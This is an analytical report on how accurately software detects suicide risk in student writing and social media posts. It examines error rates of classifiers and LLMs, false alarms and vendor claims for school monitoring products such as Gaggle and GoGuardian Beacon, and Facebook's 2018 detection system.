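The BERT classifier that Song and colleagues tested flagged 97 percent of the r/SuicideWatch posts and, its scores imply, about 1.9 percent of the r/teenagers posts. Because the two groups were the same size, 98 percent of the posts it flagged were from r/SuicideWatch (its positive predictive value, or PPV). Bloom and colleagues had people label phone messages, and 0.44 percent of the entries were related to suicide. At that base rate, the PPV would be 19 percent with the same error rates.

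F1 doesn't measure false alarms when every post in the test set is positive. Song and colleagues' second test set had 1,605 posts, all positive and written by LLMs. Their best system scored 99.8 percent on it, but a program that flagged every post would score 100 percent.

Error rates also tend to get worse outside the laboratory. Rizwan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize nine symptoms of depression, including suicidal ideation, in sentences from Reddit. It reached an average F1 of about 0.93 on sentences held back from training. When they combined it with a standard relevance filter and applied it to ordinary tweets, only 9 to 13 percent of the flagged tweets contained symptom language. The classifier had trained only on sentences that expressed a symptom, so it gave high scores to many that expressed none. Stricter cutoffs and an LLM filter instructed to exclude idioms, reactions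 to entertainment and statements about other people raised that share to between 48 and 59 percent. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the check used only 150 tweets, all of which had also been used to tune the system.

### Error rates of language models

Three studies from 2026 provide data on false positive rates (the share of harmless texts flagged) and false negative rates (the share of relevant texts missed). The rates for Bloom and colleagues were calculated from their published counts, sensitivity and positive predictive value (the share of flagged texts that were relevant).

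| Study and system | Texts | Standard of comparison | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 171,468 phone entries by 22 teenagers | Trained raters | 0.7% | 14% |
| Bloom and colleagues, keyword list | The same entries | Trained raters | 0.3% | 14% |
| Karnam and Joshi, single LLM | 250 Reddit posts | Forum of origin | 24% | 10% |
| Karnam and Joshi, single LLM | 161 chatbot responses | Human annotators | 16% | 28% |
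| Stamatis and colleagues, LLM judge | 600 conversations with a mental health chatbot | Clinicians unaware of the LLM's verdict | 0.8% (5 of 594) | 0% (0 of 6) |

The false positive rates differ so much mainly because the harmless texts differ. Karnam and Joshi took their harmless texts from forums about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and emotional support, where many posts are full of distress, whereas most phone entries are everyday chatter. Even so, a false positive rate of 0.7 percent on the phone entries meant about 1,100 false flags from 22 teenagers, and only 36 percent of GPT-4o mini's flags were correct.

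That 36 percent is generous, because the raters counted any text related to suicide as correct, including jokes. Bloom and colleagues then had staff read all 8,247 entries that the keyword list had flagged in one of their groups. Just over half were about suicide. Of those, an estimated 20 percent were jokes or hyperbole, and 14.5 percent expressed the writer's own serious, current suicidal thoughts or behavior. These figures suggest that about one flag in 13 was for the kind of entry a counselor would be looking for, even though most of the teenagers in this group had recently been suicidal. GPT-4o mini found 65 percent of the serious entries, and 34 percent of the entries it selected were serious. It had trouble distinguishing "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms".

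*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of the chatbot Ash, reports the best result, though most of its authors work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of real conversations, which is a much better test than a balanced set of forum posts. The LLM flagged 11 conversations, six of which contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. With only six cases, however, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent.

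Asking a model several times may not help much. Karnam and Joshi sampled their LLM's answers until one verdict was clearly ahead, and they report 40 percent fewer false positives on the chatbot responses. Their rates correspond to 7 errors in 44 harmless responses before and 4 in 42 after, a difference of only three errors. The false negative rate did not change.

GPT-4o mini is also a poor guide to what current models can do. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 49 LLMs and eight clinicians classified 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, inserted into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 whether the statement came at the start or after 200 turns. The LLMs got worse as the conversation went on, but eight of the nine proprietary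 models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts.

### Fiction, bereavement, dialect and other languages

None of these studies reports a separate false positive rate for short stories, writing by bereaved people or dialect. Humor has received slightly more attention. *FigSIM* (2026) tests whether models can identify irony, puns and metaphors in memes about suicide. For fiction, developers mostly offer warnings. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), for example, notes that Reddit posts may contain fiction, sarcasm or quotations. It adds that nobody can check the system's performance across demographic groups, because the data doesn't record who the writers are.

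The concern about dialect comes largely from research on toxic-language detection. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) found that software gives higher toxicity scores to text with features of African American English. It is unclear whether suicide detectors share this bias. Bloom and colleagues' keyword list flagged White teenagers more often than others, but the researchers could not tell whether those teenagers wrote about suicide more often or the list fit their language better.

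The list also contains only English terms. Researchers have studied other languages, and *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models* includes an Amharic dataset. Its annotators judged each sentence separately, however, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model uses the surrounding text. For a district where many students write in Spanish or Vietnamese, a vendor's English test results are weak evidence of how the software will perform. The district would need to run the software on a sample of its own students' writing, including stories and essays about loss, and count how many harmless pieces it flags.

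## School monitoring software and its record of false alarms

Companies that sell monitoring software to schools don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the best evidence comes from district records that reporters have obtained. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press analysis of data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, reports that Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. The figure covers alerts of every kind, and how much it reveals about suicide alerts depends on what the software reads and who checks its alerts.

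### What the products read and whom they alert

Gaggle covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. According to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an algorithm scans what students write or search for on a school laptop at any hour, and on their own devices whenever they log in to a school account. It looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide and violence, and sends a screenshot of anything it flags to Gaggle's reviewers. They alert the school if they think the problem might be serious.

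GoGuardian Beacon runs on school-issued devices and, according to GoGuardian's current documentation, covers searches, web browsing, Gmail, Outlook and other web apps. An alert gives school staff the student's name, a severity level, screenshots and recent browsing history. GoGuardian warns in the documentation that an alert "does not confirm that a student is in immediate danger." Beacon sorts suicide alerts into stages such as research, ideation and active planning, so a student looking up statistics for a paper should be categorized differently from one who has a plan.

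Each district chooses which of Beacon's categories to turn on and sets a sensitivity level for each, which is in effect a threshold. Two districts using the same product can therefore have very different false alarm rates.

The company websites that O'Daffer and colleagues examined in 2024 show how six of the products differ. The entries on human review for Gaggle and GoGuardian also draw on news reports and the companies' materials.

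| Product | How it gets access | Students' own devices | Human review | Company staff on call after hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle | School accounts | Some activity | Yes | Yes |
| GoGuardian Beacon | Software on devices, school accounts | Not mentioned | Optional | Yes |
| Lightspeed Alert | Software on devices, links to other programs | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Securly | School accounts, public posts | Some activity | Not mentioned | Yes |
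| Bark | Browser extension, school accounts | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| ManagedMethods | School accounts, links to other programs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The study counted ten of the 14 companies as using AI and six as having human reviewers, but both totals are probably too low. O'Daffer and colleagues recorded no human review at Gaggle, which does employ reviewers, and including it would raise the number with human reviewers to seven. They also left GoGuardian out of the AI group because its website did not explain how it generated alerts, but its documentation now attributes them to AI throughout.

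Human review may also cost extra. When GoGuardian launched Beacon's paid tiers in 2020, it offered review by its own staff with the top tier, Beacon 24/7. In a product sheet, GoGuardian (2021) describes the review team as optional and says the team handles "active planning" alerts. A district without that tier has to review the alerts itself.

Some products capture text that students never send. A student told Lurye that at a Florida school trying out Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it, but the software picked it up anyway and adults took the two away about five minutes later. Gaggle advertises that its web monitoring can catch draft emails about self-harm. A draft may be more honest than a sent message, but the student may also have deleted it because she didn't mean it.

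An alert sent at night is useful only if someone is awake to receive it. If Gaggle's staff think a student is in imminent danger, they phone school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers, they may ask the police for a welfare check. With a newer service called AfterHours, Gaggle's own crisis counselors phone the parents, and the school finds out the next school day. Beacon contacts people on the district's list and can try the next person if the first does not respond. Many schools send suicide alerts straight to the police on weekends and holidays, according to an essay in Time by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

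The companies now also monitor what students write to AI chatbots. Beacon covers "popular AI chat sites", and Gaggle lists AI chats among the places where struggling students ask for help. These chats are a likely source of the errors described in the previous section, because students use chatbots for fiction. Reporters who saw documents that Gaggle had flagged in Vancouver, Washington, found excerpts from role-play with chatbots among them. In a role-play, a despairing line may belong to the student's character or to the chatbot's, and software that analyzes only part of the conversation can mistake either for the student's own feelings. In promoting its latest updates, GoGuardian (2025) repeated its claim that its algorithms reduce false positives, but testing that claim would require a count of false alarms in real chats.

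### What district records show

Gaggle's reviewers had already screened the alerts that reached Lawrence. According to the company's national totals for 2024–25, its reviewers notify districts of about one incident for every 18 items they check. If schools everywhere dismissed two-thirds of these incidents, as Lawrence did, only about one in 50 reviewed items would lead to something a school considered a real issue. Lawrence may not be typical, and one incident can involve several items, but human review can remove most false alarms and still leave schools with more false alerts than correct ones.

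Homework caused more than 200 of the false alarms in Lawrence, about a quarter of all the nonissues. Gaggle also wrongly detected nudity in pictures taken by students in a photography class, and the principal's office called them in. District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, so the rate may since have fallen.

School officials decided which alerts were nonissues. They know the students and can see what an assignment asked for, so they are probably reliable at recognizing alerts set off by homework. They are less reliable about a student's state of mind, since many suicidal people don't say so when asked, and some of the alerts they dismissed may have been correct. The other alerts, a little over a third of Lawrence's total, weren't necessarily about students in danger, because a correct alert about drugs or bullying also counts as an issue. The published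 figures don't include a separate result for suicide, so that share can't be used as the positive predictive value (PPV) of Lawrence's suicide alerts.

Vancouver's records show that Gaggle raised alerts about nearly 2,200 students, or about 10 percent of the district's enrollment, between October 2023 and October 2024. Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threats of violence. Bryan and Lurye judged many of the alerts to be serious and many others to be false alarms, including one about a student essay on the importance of consent, but there is no count of either.

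A 10 percent rate alone doesn't show that the software raises too many alerts. In the CDC's survey, 14 percent of high school students had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and Gaggle also looks for other problems. But the students it flags may barely overlap with those who have considered suicide, because it finds only students who write something alarming in an account it monitors.

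At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, about one in four students had communications that triggered an alert. Its students may have more problems than others in the district, or they may write more stories and poems. The second explanation fits the earlier calculations about volume, because each additional text is another chance of a false alarm. To test it, the district could compare how many alerts at each school were correct.

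Owasso, Oklahoma, is one of the few districts with a published breakdown of alerts by type. It received close to 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, of which 281 concerned suicide and 168 harassment. If other districts have a similar mix, a school's overall false alarm rate mostly reflects alerts about something other than suicide. Owasso officials told Bryan and Lurye that they believed the technology had saved lives but that they did not track how well it worked.

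The highest count comes from New Franklin, Missouri, a district of about 400 students that uses the free version of Bark. The software has generated hundreds of thousands of alerts there since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Even 200,000 alerts would be 500 per student, or nearly one per student every school day for three years.

Bark's figure isn't comparable with Gaggle's because Bark also flags bullying and harassment, and a notice in its system doesn't necessarily lead to a phone call to the school. Jackie Starke, the district's consulting technology director, described looking for patterns and giving priority to students who had set off worrying alerts before. This is a sensible way to handle such numbers, but it means the district relies on its own ranking of students to decide which alerts to act on. Under this approach,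 a student whose first alert is the serious one has no earlier alerts to draw attention to her.

### What vendors count as a life saved

In the summer of 2016, Gaggle's own reviewers began counting the lives they saved by alerting schools to imminent suicide threats, according to *Saving Students' Lives*, a post on the company's website (Yoegel, 2017). By April 2017, the team had credited itself with helping to prevent 122 suicides that school year. Gaggle (2023) reported that it had helped save 1,562 students who were "planning or actively attempting suicide" in 2021–22, and the company's figure for 2024–25 is 1,088.

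The 1,088 lives counted as saved can't all be deaths prevented. At the CDC's rate of 9.0 suicides per 100,000 people aged 14 to 18, about 540 of the 6 million students would die by suicide in a year, and the real number would be lower because many of the students Gaggle monitors are younger. For Gaggle to have prevented 1,088 deaths, the suicide rate in its districts would have to have been at least 18 per 100,000 without it, twice the national rate for older teenagers.

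The figure makes more sense as a count of students whom Gaggle judged to be planning or attempting suicide. Most attempts aren't fatal, and the CDC's figures imply that about 670 high school students report an attempt for every death. The students Gaggle counts are probably in more danger than the average student who reports an attempt, because its staff saw signs of a plan or an attempt under way, but how many of them would have died is unknown. Stopping an attempt that a student would have survived is still a benefit, but it isn't the same as saving her life. Gaggle was more careful in an earlier infographic, where it wrote that 5,790 lives "were estimated to be saved" between 2018 and 2023.

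Of the 482,203 incidents Gaggle reported to districts in 2024–25, 26,855 led to emergency phone calls and the other 455,348 were alerts about questionable content. The 1,088 lives Gaggle claims to have saved equal 4 percent of the phone calls, so even by its own count, most calls concerned something else. The other 96 percent were not necessarily false alarms, since the calls also cover dangers such as violence.

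GoGuardian's main figure is an estimate that Beacon has "prevented 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. The same number appeared in GoGuardian's *From Crisis to Care* in September 2024 and was still in the company's documentation in June 2026. A running count would have risen in that time if Beacon had continued to prevent harm. The figure is therefore an old estimate whose end date the company no longer gives, which makes it a poor basis for judging how the current product performs.

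GoGuardian (2026) reports in a product sheet that Beacon detected more than 122,000 active planning alerts in 2025, of which more than 7,000 were escalated. That is about 6 percent, but it does not establish that the other 94 percent were false alarms.

The number of escalated alerts doesn't show how many of the 122,000 alerts were false. GoGuardian's specialists review and escalate alerts only for districts that pay for the service, and the sheet doesn't say how many alerts came from those districts. If 20,000 did, the specialists escalated 35 percent of the alerts they saw. If all of them did, the share was 6 percent. A correct alert may also go unescalated, for example because it reached a counselor during the school day, and an escalated alert can be false. GoGuardian could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how many alerts its specialists reviewed and what schools found when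 they followed up.

The same sheet cites a 2024 market research survey in which 87 percent of educators said Beacon had made their students and communities safer. The survey shows that customers like the product, but the educators had no way to see the students Beacon missed.

### Students found in time

The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from individual cases. The New York Times' *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens* reports that a 16-year-old girl in Neosho, Missouri, texted a friend one night that she planned to take her own life. The school's software sent the message to the head counselor, who passed it to the police. An officer woke the girl's mother, who did not know the district monitored what her daughter typed. They found that the girl had already begun an attempt and rushed her to a hospital.

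The alert was clearly useful here, as far as a single case can show. The danger was real, the girl's family was asleep, and the alert led someone to her within hours. Her friend also had the message and might have called for help, but nobody could count on that in the middle of the night. The newspaper pairs her story with that of a 17-year-old in Connecticut whom officers woke the same way because of a poem she had written years earlier.

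Tracy Clements, Neosho's former director of counseling, describes a similar rescue in GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools* (2024). Two weeks after the district switched on Beacon in January 2020, a GoGuardian specialist phoned her about a student's searches. Clements could not reach the parents or the school's police officer, so she drove to the house. The student told Clements she was about to kill herself. The student's parents knew she had been depressed in the past but thought she was doing well.

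Clements now works for GoGuardian, so she has an interest in the product, but the parts of her account that don't flatter it are still credible. She had expected Beacon to add work for an overworked team, and in the first week or so it mostly sent her alerts about school papers, videos and games. After the rescue, the district changed its settings to reduce alerts about assignments. It also turned off ordinary alerts at night and left emergencies to GoGuardian's specialists.

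Other school staff describe less dramatic benefits. A Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling and that an alert can lead to help. Talmage Clubbs, who succeeded Clements in Neosho, says some students deliberately type words they know will trigger an alert because they don't know how else to reach anyone. Such a student might have no plan or intention to attempt suicide, so the alert would be a false alarm under a strict definition, even though it helped her reach someone. The Vancouver counselor also noticed that once students learn the software is flagging them, they find ways around it, which may reduce its sensitivity over time.

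Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. But their count does not separate suicide from violence, and the same officials decided which alerts were real. School staff and health care providers gave RAND's researchers similar accounts. K-12 Dive reports that in some cases the software identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programs would not have found.

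Neosho's suicide figures are harder to interpret than the rescues. The district has nearly 5,000 students and had eight suicides in the four years before it adopted Beacon. The Pitch reports that there were none in the next four years and that GoGuardian credits the district's efforts with the change.

If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of four years without a suicide would have been about one in 3,000. But districts often look for new tools after an unusually bad period, and such periods tend to end. At the CDC's rate for ages 14 to 18, a district of 5,000 students would average 1.8 suicides in four years and would have none about one time in six. The chance of having none is higher in a real district, which also includes younger students, whose suicide rate is lower. A return to an ordinary rate and moderate luck could therefore produce the same record.

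Neosho had also introduced a tip line, depression screening, formal risk assessments and on-site therapy before it turned on Beacon. Clements doesn't give the software full credit, but she points out that the number of students rated "high risk" fell from almost 50 in the year before Beacon to fewer than 10 after three years, while total risk assessments stayed at about 200 a year. She takes this as a sign that counselors were reaching students earlier. She may be right, but the alerts may also have changed which students counselors assessed, bringing in more whose risk had been low all along.

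### The study of Bark's alerts

*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of a school product's data, uses the vendor's own alerts as its outcome. The team included researchers from the CDC and from Bark, the vendor. They identified 227 students for whom Bark had raised a severe alert for suicide or self-harm between July 2019 and May 2020, and matched each with five students at the same school who had been monitored for as long and had sent a similar number of emails.

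A severe alert meant that Bark's software had found a statement indicating a recent or imminent suicide attempt or self-harm, and that a trained reviewer had confirmed it was about the student who wrote it. The researchers looked at eight kinds of earlier alerts, such as those for depression, cyberbullying, profanity and drug-related content. Students with more of these kinds were more likely to have a severe alert. The odds of a severe alert were 79 times as high for students with five or more kinds as for those with none, although the estimate is imprecise (95 percent confidence interval, 34 to 180).

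The study found that students who trigger milder Bark alerts are more likely to trigger a severe one later. The evidence that the software can predict a crisis is weaker than it seems, because Bark's software produced both the warning signs and the event they were supposed to predict. A student who writes a violent novel full of swearing could set off several kinds of early alert, and then a severe one when the main character despairs. Bark's reviewers would catch some such mistakes, but they too had only the text. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective health outcomes, such as hospital admissions.

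The study also cannot provide a false alarm rate, because its design made one student in six a case, far above any real base rate. Bark's classification accuracy for severe alerts is above 95 percent, according to the paper, but for rare events a program that never raised an alert could be more accurate.

The small number of cases may mean that Bark misses students at risk. Bark said at the time that it covered more than 5 million children, but the researchers found only 227 with a severe alert in ten months. They don't report how many students they drew these from. If it was anywhere near 5 million, Bark sent severe alerts about only a tiny fraction of the students who attempt suicide, since 6 percent of high school students report an attempt in a year.

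### Whether monitoring prevents suicides

RAND's December 2023 report on school monitoring relied largely on interviews with school staff, parents and others. CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools* quotes it as a "preliminary examination" of how schools use the programs and what people think of them. In an essay for Time, RAND's researchers wrote that no study had followed up with flagged students to learn whether they were at risk, and none had looked for at-risk students the software had missed. Nor had anyone documented how schools and police responded to alerts or what happened to the students afterward. Without the first two kinds of evidence, researchers cannot estimate PPV or sensitivity, and without the third they cannot weigh rescues against harms.

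RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after an alert and that companies share data for evaluation. About a year later, in January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* still concluded that there were not enough data to know how well these tools identify students at risk. That September, a newsletter from a counselors' certification board, NBCC (2025), cited a review that put the effectiveness of AI tools at 72 to 93 percent, but those results came from social media and health records and don't show how accurate school products are.

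One study since RAND's report looks at deaths. The 2025 preprint *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares 65 counties where schools used Beacon continuously with 1,236 control counties. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that checks whether the gap between two groups changes after one of them adopts something new. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for demographics and region.

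This is better evidence than any count of lives saved, because it has a comparison group and an outcome that doesn't depend on the vendor's judgment. Its main weakness is that the Beacon counties chose to use the product. A district that buys monitoring software and keeps it for years may also have hired counselors or brought in therapists, as Neosho did, and adjusting for demographics doesn't remove that difference. The pandemic also affected counties differently during the years that matter for the comparison.

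The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A county's suicide rate includes young people who have left school and students in districts without Beacon, so if the software caused the whole 26.4 percent difference, its effect on the students it monitors would have to be even larger. That would be remarkable for a product that sends alerts and leaves treatment to others.

According to the preprint, causal conclusions are limited. GoGuardian acknowledges this but adds that the findings "strongly suggest" tools like Beacon may help prevent suicide. By September 2025 the company was citing the result as part of Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

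Even if the whole effect is real, a 26.4 percent reduction at the CDC's rate for older teenagers would prevent about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 a year. Gaggle's count of lives saved implies 18 per 100,000, more than seven times as many. The products and the students differ, but even the most favorable study of a competitor does not support a number that high. The study also contains no information about false alarms, so a district could not use it to estimate how many students Beacon would wrongly flag.

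*Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* is a study of parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that families buy for a child's phone. The researchers note that nobody has independently validated the app's alerts, so a parent's reaction can't show whether the child was in danger.

### What the alerts cost counselors

Every alert takes up the time of someone who could be seeing other students. Clubbs told The New York Times that he spent about a quarter of his working hours sorting through and responding to alerts, and that other counselors spent about a third of theirs, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?*. An administrator at the district arrived one day to 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class.

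Lawrence had more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, or about 28 a week. If staff spent half an hour on each, a modest guess for an alert that involves finding a student and talking to her, they would need 14 hours a week, about nine of them for nonissues. The Vancouver counselor has a much lighter load, with only three or four alerts a month, and the district contacts the parents immediately in about half of those cases.

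Some of the time spent on false alarms is useful. Chele Pierce, a counselor at a Vancouver high school, values the chance to meet a student she may not have met before. Even if the student turns out to be fine, a short conversation can make it easier for them to come back later. But counselors could arrange such meetings without software, including with students who rarely write anything on a school laptop.

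Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three school years, about as much as employing one extra counselor. That is roughly $5 per student per year to monitor 22,000 students day and night. The contract covers neither the hours that staff spend on alerts nor treatment for students, and rural areas often have too few mental health providers to take the students whom a school wants to refer. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND report, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that lacks the counselors to respond to them.

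Schools nevertheless find the software hard to give up. Clubbs said Neosho struggled to switch it off even for the summer, because somebody could die if it did. A counselor who ignores an alert may have to explain that decision to a grieving family, but nobody outside the school will see a record of the hours lost to 26 alerts about a class assignment.

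## Suicide detection on social platforms

Facebook's suicide-risk detection system is the best documented of any social platform's. The company began using AI to find suicidal posts in 2017 and explained its method in some detail in 2018. In September 2021 it added a notice to those explanations that they may be outdated, so they are best read as descriptions of the system at that earlier time.

### How Facebook's system worked in 2018

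Facebook first relied on lists of words and phrases. Dan Reidenberg, who ran the suicide prevention charity SAVE, helped the company identify phrases such as "I want to kill myself", because single words such as "suicide" produced many false positives, according to The Ringer (2017). But people also use such phrases to complain about homework, so the company's engineers turned to machine learning, according to a Facebook engineering post (2018).

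The first version used two classifiers, one to score the post and one to score the comments beneath it. Like the simple classifiers described earlier, they gave words and phrases weights learned from labeled posts.

Both scores then went into a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It also used the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post was on the author's own timeline or a friend's. A post with a middling text score could therefore reach the reviewers only because it appeared before dawn on a Sunday and had several worried comments.

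Facebook later added three classifiers built on DeepText, its neural network for text, which represents words with similar meanings by similar sets of numbers. Two of them rescored the post and the comments. The third scored each comment separately and was trained on comments on posts that reviewers had escalated for possible in-person help. The random forest received the maximum, the average and several percentiles of these comment scores. If one friend writes "Tell me where you are" under a post and twenty others make jokes, the average stays low but the maximum is high.

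If the final score was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer. The reviewer could dismiss it or have Facebook show the author support options, such as helpline numbers. If there were signs of imminent danger, a specialized team reviewed the case again and decided whether to contact emergency services, which the software could not do on its own.

### Training on harmless posts that worried someone

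*How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) reports that early versions of Facebook's model flagged too many harmless posts to be a useful filter for the reviewers. The problem was the choice of harmless examples, because the team had relatively few suicidal posts to train on and used all the other text posts on Facebook as counterexamples.

A hypothetical example shows why that fails. Suppose "kill myself" appears in 30 percent of suicidal posts and in one of every 100,000 ordinary posts. The phrase is then 30,000 times as common in suicidal posts, and a classifier trained on this comparison will treat it as almost conclusive evidence of danger.

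The engineers solved this by using a much smaller set of counterexamples, consisting of posts that users had reported as possibly suicidal and reviewers had judged harmless. Many of these were jokes about homework. If "kill myself" appears in 25 percent of them, it is only 1.2 times as common in the suicidal posts, so the classifier has to rely on other differences. The method is sensible and takes little extra work, and a school monitoring company could do the same with the alerts its reviewers dismiss.

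The method includes only jokes that somebody reported. Friends who recognize a running joke are unlikely to report it, so that kind of joke may never appear in the training data. The labels also come from reviewers, who seldom learn what happened to the post's author. The law professor Mason Marks points out in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* that Facebook's software may be predicting only what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk.

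Friends' comments add information that the post lacks, since friends often know whether the author is joking. Facebook found that "Are you OK?" was a strong sign that people were taking a post seriously. Posts from people in imminent danger tended to attract comments such as "Has anyone heard from him/her?", while less urgent posts tended to attract comments such as "I'm here for you."

When nobody replies to a post, the software has no comments to assess, so an isolated person who posts at four in the morning may be in great danger and still get a lower score than someone with attentive friends. Comments can also lead the software to mistake grief for suicide risk, because people write "I'm here for you" to the bereaved too. The classifier trained on comments from escalated posts should reduce these errors, since few people would write "Tell me where you are" under a memorial post.

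### Why Facebook accepted more false alarms for its reviewers

After working to reduce false alarms, Facebook ran a mix of classifiers "in order to maximize recall", or sensitivity. It did not publish how it combined them. The simplest method is to send a post to reviewers if any one classifier flags it.

Suppose two classifiers each flag 70 of 100 suicidal posts and 1,000 harmless ones. If they miss suicidal posts independently, together they find 91. If both flag 200 of the same harmless posts, reviewers receive 1,800 harmless posts instead of 1,000. Reviewers then read about 38 more harmless posts for each additional suicidal one, and the share of flagged posts that are suicidal falls from 6.5 to 4.8 percent.

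Accepting more false alarms to miss fewer suicidal posts can be reasonable when software is screening posts for human review. A false alarm that a reviewer dismisses takes some staff time, and the person who wrote the post never hears of it. Facebook doesn't respond to a suicidal post that the software misses unless a user reports it.

But a longer queue also delays help for the people who need it most, so Facebook used AI to move the most worrying reports to the front. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, a company announcement from November 2017, Guy Rosen says that staff escalated these reports to local authorities twice as quickly as others. This is weak evidence that the ranking helped, since reviewers would probably act faster on the most alarming cases whatever order they saw them in. Facebook has not said how many posts its reviewers read for each one they escalated, which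 would show how much work the emphasis on recall created.

### What the numbers show

In the month before Rosen's announcement, Facebook worked with first responders on more than 100 welfare checks prompted by its own detection. A year later, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said the company had made 3,500 reports to emergency responders in the past year, or about ten a day. Neither figure includes cases that started with a user's report.

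Davis cited the increase as a sign of "how well the technology is working and rapidly improving". It could equally reflect the system's expansion to more countries that year, a lower threshold or more false alarms. The published counts are also hard to reconcile. In September 2018, Card wrote that there had been "over 1,000" welfare checks since the program began. If that was close to the true total, Facebook would have needed about 2,500 more in the next ten weeks to reach 3,500. More likely, the true total was already well over 1,000 or the two figures measure different things.

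Facebook has never published the positive predictive value of these reports and may not know it. A spokeswoman told Marks that the company did not learn the outcomes of most welfare checks, because first responders usually keep them confidential. When Marks asked about tests of accuracy, the spokeswoman said Facebook audited its handling of suicide content as it did other content, and declined to give details.

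Davis justified withholding information by saying that details of how the AI works could allow people to "play games with the system". This is a fair reason to keep the keywords and weights secret, but not the accuracy rate, because knowing that, say, 40 percent of the software's reports were correct would not help anyone evade or trick it.

The closest thing to a public accuracy claim is in the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017), which quotes a statement that the AI was more accurate than the reports Facebook got from people. The statement would be true even if only 6 percent of the AI's reports and 5 percent of users' reports were correct.

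Missed cases are even harder to count. Marks cites an estimate of 800,000 suicides a year worldwide, so 3,500 reports would equal 0.4 percent of the deaths even if every report had concerned someone who would otherwise have died. This percentage doesn't measure the system's sensitivity, because many of those who died did not use Facebook or wrote nothing there. To estimate sensitivity, researchers would need to know how the software had scored the posts of users who later attempted suicide. Marks notes in The Regulatory Review's *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (2019) that Facebook says it deletes scores too low for review within 30 days, which protects users' privacy but also destroys the evidence of what the system missed.

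Human review can miss people too. Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a man's death during a Facebook livestream in 2020. A friend watching the video repeatedly reported it to Facebook without success, then called the local authorities, who arrived too late. Better detection software might not have helped, because Facebook already had the friend's warnings.

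### What Meta discloses now

On its current suicide prevention page, Meta describes the same basic process in far less detail than in the 2018 posts. It gives no error rates or count of welfare checks, and says only that such checks "have saved lives".

Meta also removes fictional depictions of suicide from its platforms, while allowing people to discuss their own experiences. It can therefore remove a short story from Facebook without anyone thinking that the author is in danger. That would not be a false alarm in the sense used here, but the writer might reasonably mistake it for one.

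According to the page, the technology helps Meta get timely help to people "in many countries", but the page does not list them. The European Union was the main exception from the start. Rosen wrote in 2017 that the rollout outside the US would leave out the EU "at present", without giving a reason. New Atlas links the exclusion to new European data protection rules, and Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, write that Facebook was not allowed to use the algorithms in the EU because they conflicted with data protection regulations.

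The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, gives health information special protection, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to process it. Facebook has maintained that detecting suicidal posts is not collecting health data, because the technology scores content and does not measure anyone's mental health. That distinction is hard to defend once a reviewer gives the police someone's name and location because that person may be suicidal.

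### Samaritans Radar

British users had already rejected a much simpler tool, partly over privacy concerns. On October 29, 2014, the suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, a free app that checked the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed against a list of phrases. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber the tweet with advice on offering support. The phrases included "hate myself", "help me" and "tired of being alone", according to BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

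These phrases are so common that false alarms were inevitable. *Samaritans Radar analyses Twitter to identify users at risk for suicide*, a news story from the launch, quotes a statement on the app's website that the app was "not good at sarcasm or jokes yet". Twitter users mocked the app with joke tweets, including one about ending it all with some smooth jazz.

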